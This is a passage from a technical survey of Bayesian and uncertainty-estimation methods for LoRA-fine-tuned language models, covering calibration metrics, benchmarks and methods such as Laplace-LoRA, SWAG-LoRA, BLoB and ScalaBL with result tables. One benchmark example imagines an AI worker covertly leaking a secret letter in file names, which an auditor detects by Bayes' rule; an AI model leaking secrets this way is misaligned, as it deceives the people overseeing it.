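For some uses, whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones matters more than whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, explain it as the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, a model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, and a model that gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one scores 1.

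The 100-answer example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of them and ties in 1,059, so the AUROC is 0.58, counting each tie as half. Changing the confidences from 95% and 65% to 75% and 60% cuts the ECE from 0.14 to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.58, because the order of the answers stays the same. If posterior averaging raises AUROC, it has done more than lower every confidence by the same rule.

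In selective answering, the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise declines or hands the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is its error rate on those. If the example model answers only at 95% confidence, coverage falls from 100% to 60% and risk falls from 31% to 25%. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold shows the trade-off between them. Unlike AUROC, this curve reflects the model's overall accuracy as well as how well its confidence ranks its answers.

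Experimenters can also use AUROC to test how well uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs. They mix questions like the training data with questions from elsewhere, then calculate how often an unfamiliar question gets higher entropy or mutual information than a familiar one. This differs from detecting errors, because a model may answer an unfamiliar question correctly. In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, for example, a model can be trained on drawings of logic circuits and then tested on the equivalent circuits written as formulas. If it can still solve them, high uncertainty would be a false alarm.

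### The protocol that most adapter papers share

Later tests of Bayesian adapters follow the setup used by Yang and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B separately on six datasets: the small and medium versions of Winogrande (commonsense questions with two options), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (science questions), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The training sets have between 640 and about 9,400 examples. They took the model's predictions over the answer letters, or over "True" and "False", and scored them by accuracy, ECE and NLL.

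To test the effect of distribution shift, researchers tune a model on OpenBookQA and then ask it questions from ARC, which differs slightly in subject matter, and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that differs more. Yang and colleagues used MMLU's computer science, engineering, law and health questions, while *BLoB* used its college chemistry and physics questions, so their figures for the larger shift are not comparable.

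Later papers changed this protocol little and usually average about ten samples. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, still treat each task as a choice among answer labels and average ten samples. Sharing a protocol makes papers easier to compare, but Samplawski and colleagues object that fine-tuning barely improves recent models on most of these datasets.

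The protocol does not cover most of what people use language models for. A written answer can be correct in many wordings, so a person or an automated judge has to assess it before AUROC or ECE can be calculated. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 relied on automated judges, but only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against people. In their experiments with seven uncertainty measures, the measure that ranked first under human judgement often ranked fourth to sixth under a poor automated judge. Longer answers are harder to assess because one answer may contain both true and false statements. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, conclude from a systematic review that existing metrics do not capture the meaning of longer text.

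The standard experiments also start from a pretrained model and tune it to answer with a single letter. Assistants are trained further to follow instructions and please users, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Good calibration on the letter is therefore weak evidence that an assistant's confidence is well calibrated.

### Tests with known probabilities

Ordinary datasets record only one outcome per question. If a model gives a company a 12% chance of default and the company survives, that outcome doesn't show whether 12% was right. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented worlds in which the true probability can be calculated. A fixed rule determines each outcome from hidden factors, and the model reads a memo that reveals only some of them. The three worlds concern the acceptance of scientific papers, company defaults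 and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret.

In the third world, the secret is one letter of the alphabet. With probability one half, the worker writes it at a set position in a file name, and otherwise that position holds a random letter. Suppose an auditor knows that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and the letter at that position is one of them. A leaking worker would produce that particular letter with probability 1/8, and an innocent one with probability 1/26. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a leak is

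$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.765$$

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the model's, so a model that predicts the base rate everywhere no longer gets a perfect score. Computing it requires no sampled outcomes, so it doesn't depend on which outcomes happened to occur.

The benchmark can also test calibration measures. Dai and colleagues evaluated the true probabilities, which have zero calibration error, with a measure based on the largest calibration gap in any subgroup. The estimated error was positive at every sample size they tried.

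They also found that extra evidence can make a model's probabilities worse. On the paper-acceptance task, as the number of labelled examples in the prompt rose from zero to 50, the average divergence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 to 0.411 nats, while that of Jev, a model built for making decisions, fell from 0.248 to 0.203. Their comparison covers 16 existing models and does not include posterior averaging. The memos come from fixed templates, and good probabilities in an invented credit market may not carry over to real companies.

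## Fitting a distribution around a finished adapter

The simplest way to get posterior samples is to train a LoRA adapter as usual, then work out how far its weights could move before it fits the data noticeably worse. Laplace-LoRA estimates this from the curvature of the training loss, SWAG-LoRA from the weights that training passes through, and Training-Free Bayesianization from a search over noise levels. Each method produces a Gaussian around the trained weights, and the experiments suggest that its width matters more than its shape.

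### Laplace-LoRA: a Gaussian from curvature

At a peak of the posterior the gradient is zero, so a second-order expansion of the log posterior leaves only a constant and a quadratic term. With $\hat\theta$ for the trained adapter weights,

$$\log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \log p(\hat\theta \mid D) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top (F + \lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

This is the log density of a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma = (F+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior and $F$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. For $F$, Yang and colleagues use the Fisher information, which needs only gradients and, unlike the matrix of exact second derivatives, can never produce a negative variance.

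The variance is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, and equals the prior's variance, $1/\lambda$, in directions that the data do not constrain. In a small fine-tuning task, the data leave almost every direction unconstrained. A two-choice question can constrain at most one direction, so the 640 questions in small Winogrande constrain at most 640 of about six million directions.

The full $F$ is far too large to store, so Yang and colleagues ignore correlations between layers, and they count $A$ and $B$ as separate layers. That leaves one block for each matrix, but the block for a rank-8 matrix $A$ with 4,096 inputs still has about a billion entries. Kronecker factoring shrinks it further. The gradient of a layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output, so the exact block is a sum of terms $aa^\top \otimes gg^\top$ over the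 training examples. The approximation averages the two parts separately:

$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx N\; \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

For $A$, this gives one matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 entries and one of 8 × 8. The larger one is as big as the frozen weight matrix, so storing it would cancel the adapter's memory savings. Yang and colleagues keep only its strongest directions (ten in their worked case) and update them with each new example, without forming the full matrix.

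### Setting the width and making a prediction

A developer could choose $\lambda$ on a validation set. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues instead choose the value that maximises the model evidence, which is the constant $p(D)$ from Bayes' rule. The Gaussian approximation gives it a formula, where the $f_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$:

$$\log p(D \mid \lambda) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat\theta\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\Big(1 + \frac{f_i}{\lambda}\Big)$$

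As $\lambda$ grows, the second term falls because a narrower prior makes the trained weights less probable, and the third term rises because the prior puts less of its probability on weights that fit the data badly. Finding the best balance takes 100 gradient steps and requires no held-out questions.

The obvious way to predict would be to draw adapter weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each draw. But a draw can land where the quadratic no longer describes the loss, and the network may predict badly there. Laplace methods usually do better with a linearised network, which replaces each logit with its tangent at the trained weights:

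$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

Here $J(x)$ holds the gradient of each logit with respect to the adapter weights. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so the logits are Gaussian with mean $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$ and covariance $J \Sigma J^\top$. Laplace-LoRA samples logits directly from this Gaussian, applies softmax to each sample and averages the probabilities. It needs one gradient per logit, which is four for a four-option question but 32,000 for Llama-2's whole vocabulary, so the method suits multiple-choice answers better than free text.

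Suppose the trained adapter gives answer A a logit 3 higher than answer B on two different questions, for a confidence of 95% on both. If the standard deviation of that difference is 1 on the first question and 3 on the second, averaging lowers the confidence to 93% and 81%. With only two options, symmetric noise like this changes the confidence but never the preferred answer, so accuracy on small Winogrande barely changed, from 67.4% before averaging to 67.3% after.

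Yang and colleagues also tried two formulas that avoid the random draws, but both leave out the covariance between logits and often did worse. The covariance matters because softmax depends only on differences between logits. If all four logits rise by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, so noise that the logits share should not lower the confidence.

### Results on Llama-2 7B

The rank-8 adapters covered the query and value matrices and the output layer. Yang and colleagues trained on four questions per step and compared the methods after 5,000 steps, with no validation set. The table gives ECE in percentage points, followed by NLL.

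| Method | Small Winogrande | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2 / 3.15 | 16.1 / 0.99 | 4.0 / 0.35 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 samples | 29.4 / 2.81 | 15.0 / 0.95 | 4.1 / 0.35 |
| Average of the last 3 checkpoints | 29.7 / 2.58 | 12.4 / 0.76 | 1.2 / 0.33 |
| Ensemble of 3 adapters | 24.7 / 2.46 | 13.3 / 0.87 | 3.5 / 0.34 |
| Laplace-LoRA, output layer only | 22.8 / 0.98 | 15.8 / 0.97 | 4.0 / 0.35 |
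| Laplace-LoRA, all layers | 2.1 / 0.60 | 6.4 / 0.65 | 2.1 / 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA's largest gain across the six datasets is on small Winogrande, where the adapter had made the most passes through its training data. Even there, its NLL of 0.60 is only slightly better than the 0.63 obtained by assigning 67.3% confidence to every answer. On BoolQ, ordinary fine-tuning produced little overconfidence, and averaging the last three checkpoints did slightly better than Laplace-LoRA.

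Using the evidence to set the noise level can also add too much noise. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, Laplace-LoRA had or tied for the best NLL on every dataset. But its ECE was 21.6% on ARC-Easy, up from 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 21.8% on ARC-Challenge, up from 16.1%. The ARC-Easy model was right 89.4% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 10.6 of the 21.6 points. At least half of the error must therefore come from underconfidence.

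### Shape and width

The output-layer variant helped on small Winogrande and the two ARC datasets but made almost no difference on the other three. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the Gaussian over the output layer alone being too narrow. When they applied the method to all layers, nearly all the variance in the logits came from the earlier ones.

They also tried a diagonal approximation, which ignores all correlations between weights. With $\lambda$ chosen using the evidence, it raised the ECE on BoolQ from 4.0% to 17.0% and cut accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 66.3% to 63.2%. They concluded that the correlations captured by the Kronecker factors are important.

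A second experiment complicates that conclusion. Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data and picked the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. They chose $\lambda$ to minimise NLL on the held-out questions and fitted a temperature on the same questions.

| Dataset | NLL, ordinary | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, diagonal Laplace | NLL, Kronecker Laplace | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Kronecker Laplace |
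|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Winogrande | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium Winogrande | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

When the width is fitted to held-out answers, the diagonal approximation matches the Kronecker one to within 0.01 nats everywhere. The output-layer variant also recovers, and its ECE of 3.8% on medium Winogrande is the lowest. Yang and colleagues explain this recovery by saying that the fit can loosen the prior until the logits vary enough, even if this puts the uncertainty in a layer where Bayes' rule would put little. The same explanation fits the diagonal version. The Kronecker factors seem to matter mainly when the width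 is chosen from the evidence alone.

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieves more than four fifths of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in NLL on five of the six datasets, but less than half on OpenBookQA. Laplace-LoRA has lower ECE on every dataset except ARC-Challenge, where temperature scaling does better. On small Winogrande, neither method gets below an NLL of 0.63, which is the result of assigning 67% confidence to every prediction.

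Evidence tuning has a practical advantage that this comparison leaves out. It doesn't require setting any questions aside, so the adapter can train on all of them, which is useful when there are few. On small Winogrande, that meant training on 640 questions instead of 512, and the NLL was 0.60 instead of 0.66. The two runs stopped at different checkpoints, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference.

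### Unfamiliar questions

Laplace-LoRA should have its clearest advantage over temperature scaling on questions unlike the training data, because the variance of its logits depends on the input and can grow on such questions. Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every question.

Yang and colleagues tested this with the adapter tuned on OpenBookQA. In the runs without a validation set, Laplace-LoRA lowered the ECE on MMLU's health questions from 34.2% to 17.9%, on computer science from 34.2% to 15.8%, on law from 35.2% to 24.7% and on engineering from 38.4% to 25.5%. These reductions are large, but the remaining errors are large too. Assigning a probability of 25% to each of four options gives an NLL of 1.39. Laplace-LoRA's NLL was 1.35 on computer science, 1.50 on health, 1.58 on engineering and 1.74 on law, so on three of the four subjects its probabilities were worse than uniform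 ones. Its ECE was much lower on the more familiar ARC questions, at 8.8% on ARC-Challenge and 6.2% on ARC-Easy.

With the validation set instead, temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA were about level. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 17.4% on health and 22.7% on law, compared with 17.6% and 23.9% for Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE on computer science (14.5% against 16.4%) and engineering (12.8% against 16.1%). These gaps are small, since the temperature scaling results varied by about five points between runs. If the variance does grow on unfamiliar questions, it does not grow enough to give Laplace-LoRA a clear lead.

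### SWAG-LoRA: a Gaussian from the training path

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, avoid computing curvature. They run the optimiser at a constant learning rate, half the maximum used in fine-tuning, so that the adapter weights keep moving around a good solution instead of settling. They record the weights along the way and fit a Gaussian to them:

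$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\bar\theta,\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\big)\Big)$$

The mean $\bar\theta$ is the average of the recorded weights. $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the variance of each weight, and $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$ captures how the weights varied together over the last few recordings. The weights move further in directions where the loss is flat, so their spread roughly indicates the shape of the posterior. But the spread also depends on the learning rate and batch size, which don't affect the true posterior. A separate scale factor can widen or narrow the Gaussian. Onal and colleagues left it at 1 but noted that a user could tune it to trade accuracy against calibration.

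Their experiments on Llama-2 7B separate the effect of averaging weights from that of averaging predictions. On OpenBookQA, ordinary fine-tuning had an accuracy of 77.9% and an NLL of 0.68. Predicting once from the mean weights $\bar\theta$ raised accuracy to 81.2% but worsened the NLL to 1.00. Averaging the predictions of 15 samples from the Gaussian kept accuracy at a similar level, 81.9%, and lowered the NLL to 0.60. MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each of five separately trained adapters, reached an accuracy of 82.8% and an NLL of 0.49.

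But on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice dataset, SWAG's single Gaussian had a worse NLL than ordinary fine-tuning (0.79 against 0.69), while MultiSWAG scored 0.59. SWAG was also worse at recognising unfamiliar questions. When Onal and colleagues used entropy to tell ARC-Easy questions from OpenBookQA ones, the AUROC was 0.78 for an ordinary adapter, 0.72 for SWAG and 0.92 for MultiSWAG. A plain ensemble of five adapters reached 0.94, so MultiSWAG's advantage on this test came from training several adapters and not from the Gaussians around them.

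Onal and colleagues describe MultiSWAG as on par with Laplace-LoRA, but they took the Laplace-LoRA figures from Yang and colleagues, whose adapters performed very differently before any correction. On ARC-Challenge, ordinary fine-tuning had an accuracy of 57.8% and an NLL of 1.14 in one paper, and 66.3% and 3.28 in the other. Comparing the corrected models therefore mixes the effect of the correction with that of the training schedule.

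The training schedule can matter more than the correction. On MMLU's law questions, Onal and colleagues' uncorrected adapter had an ECE of 15.2% and an NLL of 1.40. Yang and colleagues' adapter, corrected with Laplace-LoRA, was slightly more accurate but had an ECE of 24.7% and an NLL of 1.74. MultiSWAG gave Onal and colleagues' adapter almost no benefit, with an ECE of 13.9% and an NLL of 1.42.

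### Training-Free Bayesianization: a search for the width

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) take any trained adapter, leave $B$ unchanged and add Gaussian noise to $A$. All layers share one noise scale $\sigma$, so the problem reduces to choosing that number.

Adding equal noise to every entry of $A$ would have an arbitrary effect, because doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model unchanged but doubles the effect of the noise. To avoid this, Shi and colleagues decompose $B$ as $U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$, move $V^\top$ into $A$, and give row $i$ of the new $A$ noise with standard deviation $\sigma/d_i$. Multiplying by the remaining $U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ cancels the $d_i$, so the full weight matrix gets noise of the same size $\sigma$ in every direction that $B$ can reach.

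To choose $\sigma$, they need a set of inputs, called the anchor dataset, and a measure of loss $\ell$ on it. They search for the largest noise scale that changes the loss by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\max \sigma \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\ell(\sigma) - \ell(0)| \le \epsilon$$

In the main experiments, the anchor is 500 training questions without their labels. The adapter's answers before noise is added serve as labels, the loss is NLL, and the tolerance is 0.3% of the starting loss. Five rounds of bisection find a $\sigma$ between about 0.003 and 0.006. The final prediction is the average of the predictions from ten noisy copies of the adapter.

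The theoretical justification comes from variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by minimising the average loss plus a penalty for departing from the prior. Shi and colleagues use a prior with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, centred on the trained weights. For a rank-$r$ matrix $A$ with $n$ inputs, the penalty is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\sigma) = \frac{nr}{2}\Big[\log\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_p^2}\Big]$$

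which falls steadily as $\sigma$ rises towards $\sigma_p$. More noise lowers the penalty and raises the loss. If the loss is convex in $\sigma$ over the relevant range, then for any weight on the penalty there is some cap on the loss that leads to the same $\sigma$. Maximising the noise under a cap is therefore a form of variational inference.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable tolerance exists but doesn't give its value. Shi and colleagues chose 0.3% because it worked across their datasets and adapters. Ordinary variational inference weights the penalty by one over the number of training examples, and the proof doesn't connect that weight to the 0.3% tolerance. Their prior is also unusual because it is centred on the trained weights and so already depends on the training data.

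The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B after five passes through each training set. Shi and colleagues added noise to an ordinary adapter and also to the mean weights learned by *BLoB*, whose learned variances they discarded. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Dataset | Ordinary adapter | With searched noise | *BLoB* mean only | With searched noise | Full *BLoB* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
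| Small Winogrande | 17.0 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.4 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Medium Winogrande | 13.8 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| BoolQ | 8.7 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

For the ordinary adapter, the noise removes 15% to 29% of the calibration error and lowers NLL by similar proportions, a modest gain that requires no further training. Around the *BLoB* mean, the same search roughly halves the error and does about as well as the variances *BLoB* learned during training. As with the diagonal version of Laplace-LoRA, a simple Gaussian of a suitable width performs like a more elaborate one.

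Shi and colleagues also trained single adapters on all six datasets together, for two passes. With Llama-3.1-8B, noise cut the ECE from 4.7% to 1.1% but barely changed the NLL, which fell from 0.35 to 0.34. Stopping after one pass instead gave an ECE of 1.5%, so less training would have achieved most of the improvement. But accuracy was lower, at 85.0% after one pass compared with 86.5% after two passes with noise. The gap was larger with Llama-2 7B, at 76.9% compared with 81.3%.

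### Is the search a form of calibration?

Laplace-LoRA uses held-out data to calibrate the model when $\lambda$ is chosen on a validation set, but not when it is chosen by the evidence. Training-Free Bayesianization, in its main form, does not calibrate on held-out data either. It uses the adapter's own answers as labels, so the NLL is the negative log of the adapter's confidence in those answers. The search therefore measures how quickly that confidence drops as the noise grows, not whether the answers are right. Two adapters whose confidence drops in the same way would get the same $\sigma$, even if one were right 90% of the time and the other 60%.

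The choice of tolerance can still reflect knowledge about overconfidence. Shi and colleagues advise a larger tolerance for an overfitted adapter, and on Llama-2 7B they set it to 1% or 0.5% depending on how overfitted the adapter was. A developer would naturally judge this from held-out questions with known answers. The tolerance then plays the same role as a temperature, which the developer could have fitted directly on those questions. Even with the adjusted tolerance, the ordinary adapter's ECE on small Winogrande only fell from 29.8% to 16.3%.

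Small changes in the procedure can also have large effects. Shi and colleagues tried an alternative rule that allows the noise to change up to 1% of the adapter's answers. For the *BLoB* mean, this lowered the ECE on small Winogrande from 8.2% to 3.0% but raised it on medium Winogrande from 3.8% to 7.4%. They also replaced the training questions in the anchor with unlabelled test questions. They describe the effect as negligible, and it was small on the six familiar datasets, but for the ordinary adapter tuned on OpenBookQA, the switch raised the ECE on college chemistry from 14.6% to 29.7%, compared with 32.5% without noise. Without labelled chemistry questions, a developer could not tell which of the two noise levels to use.

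## Learning the distribution during fine-tuning

In tests by Shi and colleagues, adding noise around an ordinary adapter removed less than a third of its calibration error, while adding noise around the mean that *BLoB* had learned removed about half. The centre of a Gaussian therefore matters as well as its width. Variational methods learn both together by adding noise to the weights during fine-tuning. This noise also changes the weights that training produces, so an improvement may come from better weights, from averaging predictions, or both.

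### Variational inference

Let $q(\theta)$ be a distribution that is easy to sample from, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation for each weight. Variational inference adjusts $q$ until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Computing that distance directly would require the intractable constant $p(D)$, but Bayes' rule can be rearranged into

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\big)$$

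The left side doesn't depend on $q$, and the last term is the distance from $q$ to the posterior, which is never negative. The two terms in the brace therefore add up to at most $\log p(D)$, the log of the evidence, which gives the bound its name. Raising the bound reduces the distance by the same amount, and neither term in the bound contains $p(D)$.

The expected log-likelihood is highest when $q$ puts all its probability on the best-fitting weights. The other term in the bound penalises this by measuring how far $q$ is from the prior. For a single weight with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and a prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the penalty is

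$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{\sigma_p}{s} + \frac{s^2 + m^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks to zero. If the total training loss has curvature $c$ around $m$, noise of size $s$ raises the expected loss by about $cs^2/2$. The best compromise is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{c + 1/\sigma_p^2}$$

With $\sigma_p = 1$, a weight with a curvature of 99 gets a standard deviation of 0.1, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1. Laplace-LoRA would give the same variance for a single weight, but a variational method adds noise to the weights while the mean is still moving. This noise raises the average loss more in a sharp minimum than in a flat one, so training tends to settle in flatter regions.

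Optimising the bound requires the gradient of an average over a distribution that changes during training. The reparameterisation trick solves this by writing each sampled weight as $\theta = m + s\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ comes from a fixed standard Gaussian. If $g$ is the ordinary gradient of the loss at the noisy weight, then the gradient for $m$ is $g$ and the gradient for $s$ is $g\epsilon$. Where the loss curves upwards with curvature $c$, $g$ tends to be larger when $\epsilon$ is larger, so $g\epsilon$ averages to about $cs$. The loss therefore pushes $s$ down, while the penalty pushes it up. A single draw of $\epsilon$ per training step gives a noisy but unbiased gradient, so a step takes little more compute than in ordinary fine-tuning.

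Giving each weight an independent Gaussian keeps $q$ small but tends to make it too narrow. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a variance of only 0.19, because wider independent noise would often produce combinations that the data rule out.

### BLoB: a Gaussian on one adapter matrix

*BLoB* learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the adapter matrix $A$, and trains $B$ in the ordinary way. A sampled weight matrix is

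$$W = W_0 + B\,(M + \Omega \circ E)$$

where $M$ holds the means, $\Omega$ the standard deviations and $E$ fresh Gaussian noise, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Noise on $B$ as well would make the correction a product of two random matrices and cause large fluctuations early in training. Since $B$ mixes the rows of $A$, the entries of $W$ have correlated noise even though the entries of $A$ are independent.

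The prior on $A$ is a Gaussian centred on zero. *BLoB* proves that this is equivalent to a prior on the full weights centred on the pretrained model, so the penalty discourages departures from that model. However, the covariance of the equivalent prior depends on $B$, which is learned from the training data, so this prior is not fixed in advance. In practice, its width is a setting that trades accuracy against calibration.

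An older method, Bayes by Backprop, reaches only 56.5% accuracy on the two-choice questions of small Winogrande when applied to $A$ in the same way. *BLoB* expresses each standard deviation as the square of a trainable number, which lets tiny values grow quickly at the start. It also uses Flipout, which randomly flips the signs of the noise so that each example in a batch gets different noise. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) later found that Flipout made no noticeable difference.

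Each training step uses one noisy draw of the weights, and the final prediction averages the predictions from ten draws. The main experiment, on Llama-2 7B, also includes predictions from the mean weights $M$ alone, which separates the effect of noisy training from that of averaging. Each cell below gives accuracy (%), ECE (percentage points) and NLL.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Posterior mean, one pass | Average of 10 samples |
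|---|---|---|---|
| Small Winogrande | 69.0 / 29.8 / 3.17 | 70.9 / 20.6 / 0.91 | 69.1 / 9.4 / 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 69.1 / 29.0 / 2.85 | 70.8 / 20.6 / 1.19 | 68.8 / 9.6 / 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.7 / 13.1 / 1.17 | 86.7 / 9.4 / 0.56 | 85.6 / 3.6 / 0.40 |
| Medium Winogrande | 74.5 / 20.6 / 0.95 | 74.6 / 11.2 / 0.60 | 73.7 / 3.0 / 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 81.5 / 12.6 / 0.73 | 82.7 / 8.4 / 0.56 | 81.5 / 3.8 / 0.50 |
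| BoolQ | 86.5 / 3.2 / 0.32 | 86.8 / 2.5 / 0.32 | 87.0 / 1.4 / 0.31 |

On every dataset except BoolQ, where NLL hardly changes, the mean weights alone achieve 74% to 89% of the total reduction in NLL. Most of that improvement therefore comes from training with noise and needs only one pass at prediction time. Averaging matters more for ECE, accounting for 47% to 61% of the reduction. Five samples give most of this benefit. Average ECE across the six datasets is 12.1% with the mean weights, 6.3% with five samples and 5.1% with ten.

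Averaging over ten samples also lowers accuracy on five of the six datasets, by up to 2 points compared with using the mean weights. This loss roughly cancels the accuracy gained from noisy training.

Noisy training may help partly by protecting against training for too long. Every model trained for 5,000 steps, so it repeated the smallest training sets, small Winogrande and ARC-Challenge, the most times. The mean weights lower NLL most on these two datasets.

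The gains are smaller on unfamiliar questions. After tuning on OpenBookQA, the NLL on college chemistry was 1.56 for ordinary fine-tuning, 1.44 for the mean weights and 1.38 for predictions averaged over ten samples of the weights. On college physics it was 1.66, 1.53 and 1.46. Uniform probabilities would score 1.39, which is about the same as the ten-sample average on chemistry and better than it on physics.

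### ScalaBL: eight random numbers per matrix

*BLoB* adds about 40% to the number of trainable parameters. ScalaBL, the method that Samplawski and colleagues propose, needs far fewer because it leaves both adapter matrices without noise and places random scale factors between them:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A, \qquad s_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$$

A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight components, each the product of one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. Sampling $s$ strengthens or weakens these components but can't add a direction that wasn't learned in training. Each adapted matrix needs eight means and eight standard deviations, for a total of 912 extra numbers in Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 1.6 million for *BLoB*.

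ScalaBL's much smaller distribution performs nearly as well as *BLoB*'s. On Qwen2.5-7B, ECE averaged over the six usual datasets was 10.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, 3.7% for *BLoB* and 4.0% for ScalaBL. The two Bayesian methods' NLLs were within 0.02 of each other on every dataset. As with the Gaussians fitted after training, a detailed distribution over the adapter seems to add little.

Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics card with Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model that Samplawski and colleagues tested. ScalaBL needed 2,064 extra numbers for this model and BLoB needed about 5.3 million. The difference saves little memory overall, because 5.3 million numbers occupy about 21 megabytes at 32 bits each, while the frozen model occupies about 64 gigabytes.

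Average ECE at this size was 5.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, 4.4% for ScalaBL and 4.0% for BLoB, so the gain from ScalaBL fell from about 6 points to less than 1. Model size may not fully explain the drop, because Samplawski and colleagues also halved the number of examples per step to fit the larger model, but kept 5,000 steps. The 32-billion-parameter model therefore made half as many passes through the data and had less opportunity to become overconfident.

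A more important drawback is the computation needed at prediction time. Like *BLoB*, ScalaBL needs a full pass through the network for every sample. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) avoids this by learning a distribution over the last layer only, so all the samples can share one pass through the rest of the network. Yang and colleagues had little success on three of six datasets when they fitted a Gaussian to the output layer after training. The newer method instead trains the adapters and the last layer's distribution together, and can then refine the distribution's covariance with a Laplace approximation. It reportedly beats existing methods in both accuracy and calibration on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

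### IVON-LoRA: variance from the optimiser

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, get the variance almost for free. They replace AdamW, the standard optimiser, with IVON, which Shen and colleagues had used to pretrain versions of GPT-2. Both optimisers keep one number per weight that sets the size of its training steps. In IVON, that number is a running estimate $h$ of the curvature of the average loss. The reparameterisation trick supplies the estimate, because $g\epsilon/s$ averages to the curvature. The variance is then

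$$v = \frac{1}{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}$$

where $\delta$ is the strength of weight decay and $\lambda$ is the effective sample size. If $\lambda$ equals the number of training examples, this is the earlier formula for $s^2$, with $\lambda h$ as the curvature of the total loss and $\lambda\delta$ as the precision of the prior. A larger $\lambda$ gives a narrower distribution, one form of "cold" posterior. The noise covers both $A$ and $B$, and the additional work takes less than 1% of the time of a training step.

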